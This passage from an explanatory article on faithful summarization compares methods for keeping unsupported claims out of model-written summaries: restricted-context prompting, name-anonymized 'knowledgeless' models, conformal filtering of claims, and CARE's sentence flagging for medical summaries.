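The versions differ in how much they restrict the model. The fine-tuned version gives the model only the selected pieces and the sentences written so far. The version for Gemini, a general-purpose model, leaves the surrounding text in the prompt and marks the selected pieces. A variant of the Gemini version plans and writes the whole summary in one response.

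People who judged the single-response variant's news summaries found that the selected pieces fully supported 79.9% of sentences. When Gemini cited whole articles in the usual way, the citations supported 89.3%, but people took 47 seconds to check a text, compared with 22 seconds for the variant. About 42% of the variant's sentences that lacked full support had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as a selected piece or in the one next to it. Much of the extra material therefore came from nearby text that the model could still see, not from its memory.

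Removing the surrounding text gives a more exact guarantee. The model writes each sentence without seeing any of the source except the selected pieces and whatever its earlier sentences contain. If the summary gives a birthplace found in neither, the model must have remembered or invented it. This makes additions easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

### Models that never learned the names

A developer could instead try to leave the facts out of $p$. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on text without names. A program replaced the name of each person, place, organization or event with a placeholder such as PERSON184, and reused it whenever the name recurred in the document. When someone uses the model, the program replaces the names in the request and the sources in the same way, then restores them in the output.

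For each knowledgeless model, the team trained an ordinary one with the same design on the original version of the same text. This is the paired comparison described above, applied to almost all names at once. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter pair. LAMA and SQuAD test models on factual questions, and HaluBench tests whether they can spot hallucinations.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
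|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no source | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| LAMA, with a source | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD, no source | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with a source | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| HaluBench, with a source | 67.7% | 75.8% |

Giving the ordinary model a source raised its LAMA score by only 6.5 points, so it may have known most of the answers already. The knowledgeless model gained 46 points, so nearly all its correct answers must have come from the source. This is more direct evidence of where answers came from than any check on a finished summary gives, but it applies to the model's answers as a group, not to individual answers.

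A model with little stored knowledge can still make things up. When two smaller models could search Wikipedia, 13.2% of the knowledgeless model's answers to one set of questions were unsupported, compared with 21.5% of the ordinary model's.

Some facts also got through. The program missed 10% to 13% of names, and descriptions such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name. The team kept numbers and dates because these help a text make sense, so a knowledgeless model could still replace a contract's unusual notice period with the usual one.

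The models lose nearly all the factual knowledge that people use a chatbot for, and they decline to answer more often. Hiding names can also make a source harder to follow, because the program generally gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders and a model may not treat them as the same person. Training was also harder. The knowledgeless models were much worse at predicting the next token, partly because the placeholders are arbitrary and can't be predicted from the rest of the sentence.

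A developer can't convert an existing model just by training it further on anonymized text. That lowered an ordinary model's score without sources only from 34.1% to 28.5%, while a model trained on such text from the start scored 2.9%. Cohen and colleagues didn't test summaries, and their models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens. They leave open whether the results hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

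### Conformal filtering

The remaining approach is to let the model add unsupported claims, then remove them with a guaranteed probability of success. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a model's output into claims, score each one, and delete those that score below a threshold. The scores can come from any method, including an entailment checker. The guarantee comes from choosing the threshold by a method called *conformal prediction*.

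Suppose someone has labelled every claim in nine past summaries as supported or unsupported, and a checker has scored them all. For each summary, write down the highest score that any unsupported claim received, or 0 if there were none. In order, the nine numbers might be:

0, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.62, 0.91

A threshold of 0.31 would have removed every unsupported claim from the first five summaries but not from the last four. If $n$ is the number of labelled summaries and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of failure, the right threshold is the $k$th smallest number, where

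$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For a 20% chance of failure, $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is 0.62 and the filter keeps only claims that score above it. In the earlier example, the filter would remove the claim about Columbus, which scored 0.04, and keep the other three, which scored at least 0.95.

To see why this works, consider the next summary. It has its own highest unsupported score, which nobody knows. If that summary comes from the same process as the other nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. In eight cases out of ten it is no higher than 0.62, and the filter removes every unsupported claim. The guarantee is therefore

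$$P(\text{every remaining claim is supported}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

A stricter guarantee requires more labelled summaries. Lowering the allowed chance of failure to 10% would raise the threshold to 0.91. At 5%, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine numbers, so the filter would have to delete everything. Limiting the chance of failure to 5% takes at least 19 labelled summaries, and limiting it to 1% takes at least 99.

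Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 requests of each kind. Before filtering, about a quarter of its short biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half the claims.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only the property that was labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google, so a true claim counted as correct wherever it came from. A filter calibrated this way could keep Nicklaus's birthplace without violating its guarantee. The mathematics works equally well for whether the permitted sources support a claim, but whoever labels the summaries must then mark true claims missing from those sources as unsupported. If the checker gives such claims high scores, the threshold will rise and the filter will delete many supported claims too.

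The new summaries must also resemble the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models given reference texts, such as the Wikipedia page of the person whose biography they were writing. When the team set the threshold using claims by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's text, the share of outputs without errors could fall below the target. That share also fell sharply when the team replaced some of the correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration examples restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty.

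An empty output counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many outputs keep at least one claim and how many of those are free of errors. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found the same trade-off in agents that search for their own evidence. With stricter targets, fewer answers contained any claims, but those that did were more often fully supported.

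The guarantee is also an average over documents. If one contract in ten is long, a filter can meet a 90% guarantee by succeeding on 95% of short contracts and only 45% of long ones. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets too, so an unlucky set of labelled examples can make the threshold too low.

Finally, a model usually joins the surviving claims into a paragraph, and the proof assumes that it adds nothing in the process. Printing the claims as a list avoids this risk. Even then, the guarantee covers only whether the permitted sources support the claims, not whether the model took the claims from those sources.

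Filtering can't make a poor summarizer reliable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studied a related method on 716 combinations of models, tasks and settings. At strict targets, the most powerful of three statistical tests could certify only 80 of them. On one set of questions, where the average error was 80%, nothing could be certified even with a permitted error of 20%.

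### Flagging sentences in medical summaries

Deleting claims is risky in medicine, where a missing diagnosis can do as much harm as a false one. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, therefore leave the summary intact and flag doubtful sentences for a clinician to check. They count a failure whenever a summary contains at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. Sentences that score at or below a threshold $\lambda$ get a flag, and the system uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

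$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of the $n$ labelled summaries that would fail. With 350 labelled summaries and $\alpha = 0.15$, at most 51 may fail.

The team tested this on five collections, including hospital records, radiology reports and biomedical articles. On average, 5.7% to 12.8% of new summaries failed, within the 15% limit. The system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Rejecting whole summaries would have given the same guarantee but discarded 28% to 84% of them.

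A separate part of CARE looks for important source sentences that the summary leaves out. In the three collections with the longest documents, it had to show clinicians 62% to 72% of the source, which saves them little reading. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) also uses conformal prediction to keep important content, which is a different guarantee from keeping unsupported content out.

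CARE's guarantee for unsupported sentences has a weakness with imported claims, because GPT-5 supplied the labels and GPT-5-mini supplied the scores, and the two models may well share the same stored facts. If both accept a true addition as supported, as GPT-5 often did in VeriGray, the addition isn't counted as an error in either calibration or testing. When Bedi and colleagues deliberately added label errors that matched the scoring model's mistakes, the failure rate on one collection rose to 27%.

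Labels from people would avoid this problem. Two clinicians labelled 46 of the documents, and the existing thresholds flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences they found. This is encouraging, but the study doesn't report how many of the 83 were true facts from outside the record. A firm that wants to keep such facts out should have people label its calibration summaries and tell them to reject anything the source doesn't support.

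A correct flag helps only if someone acts on it. In a small trial, three clinicians edited unsupported sentences about as often without a flag as with one.
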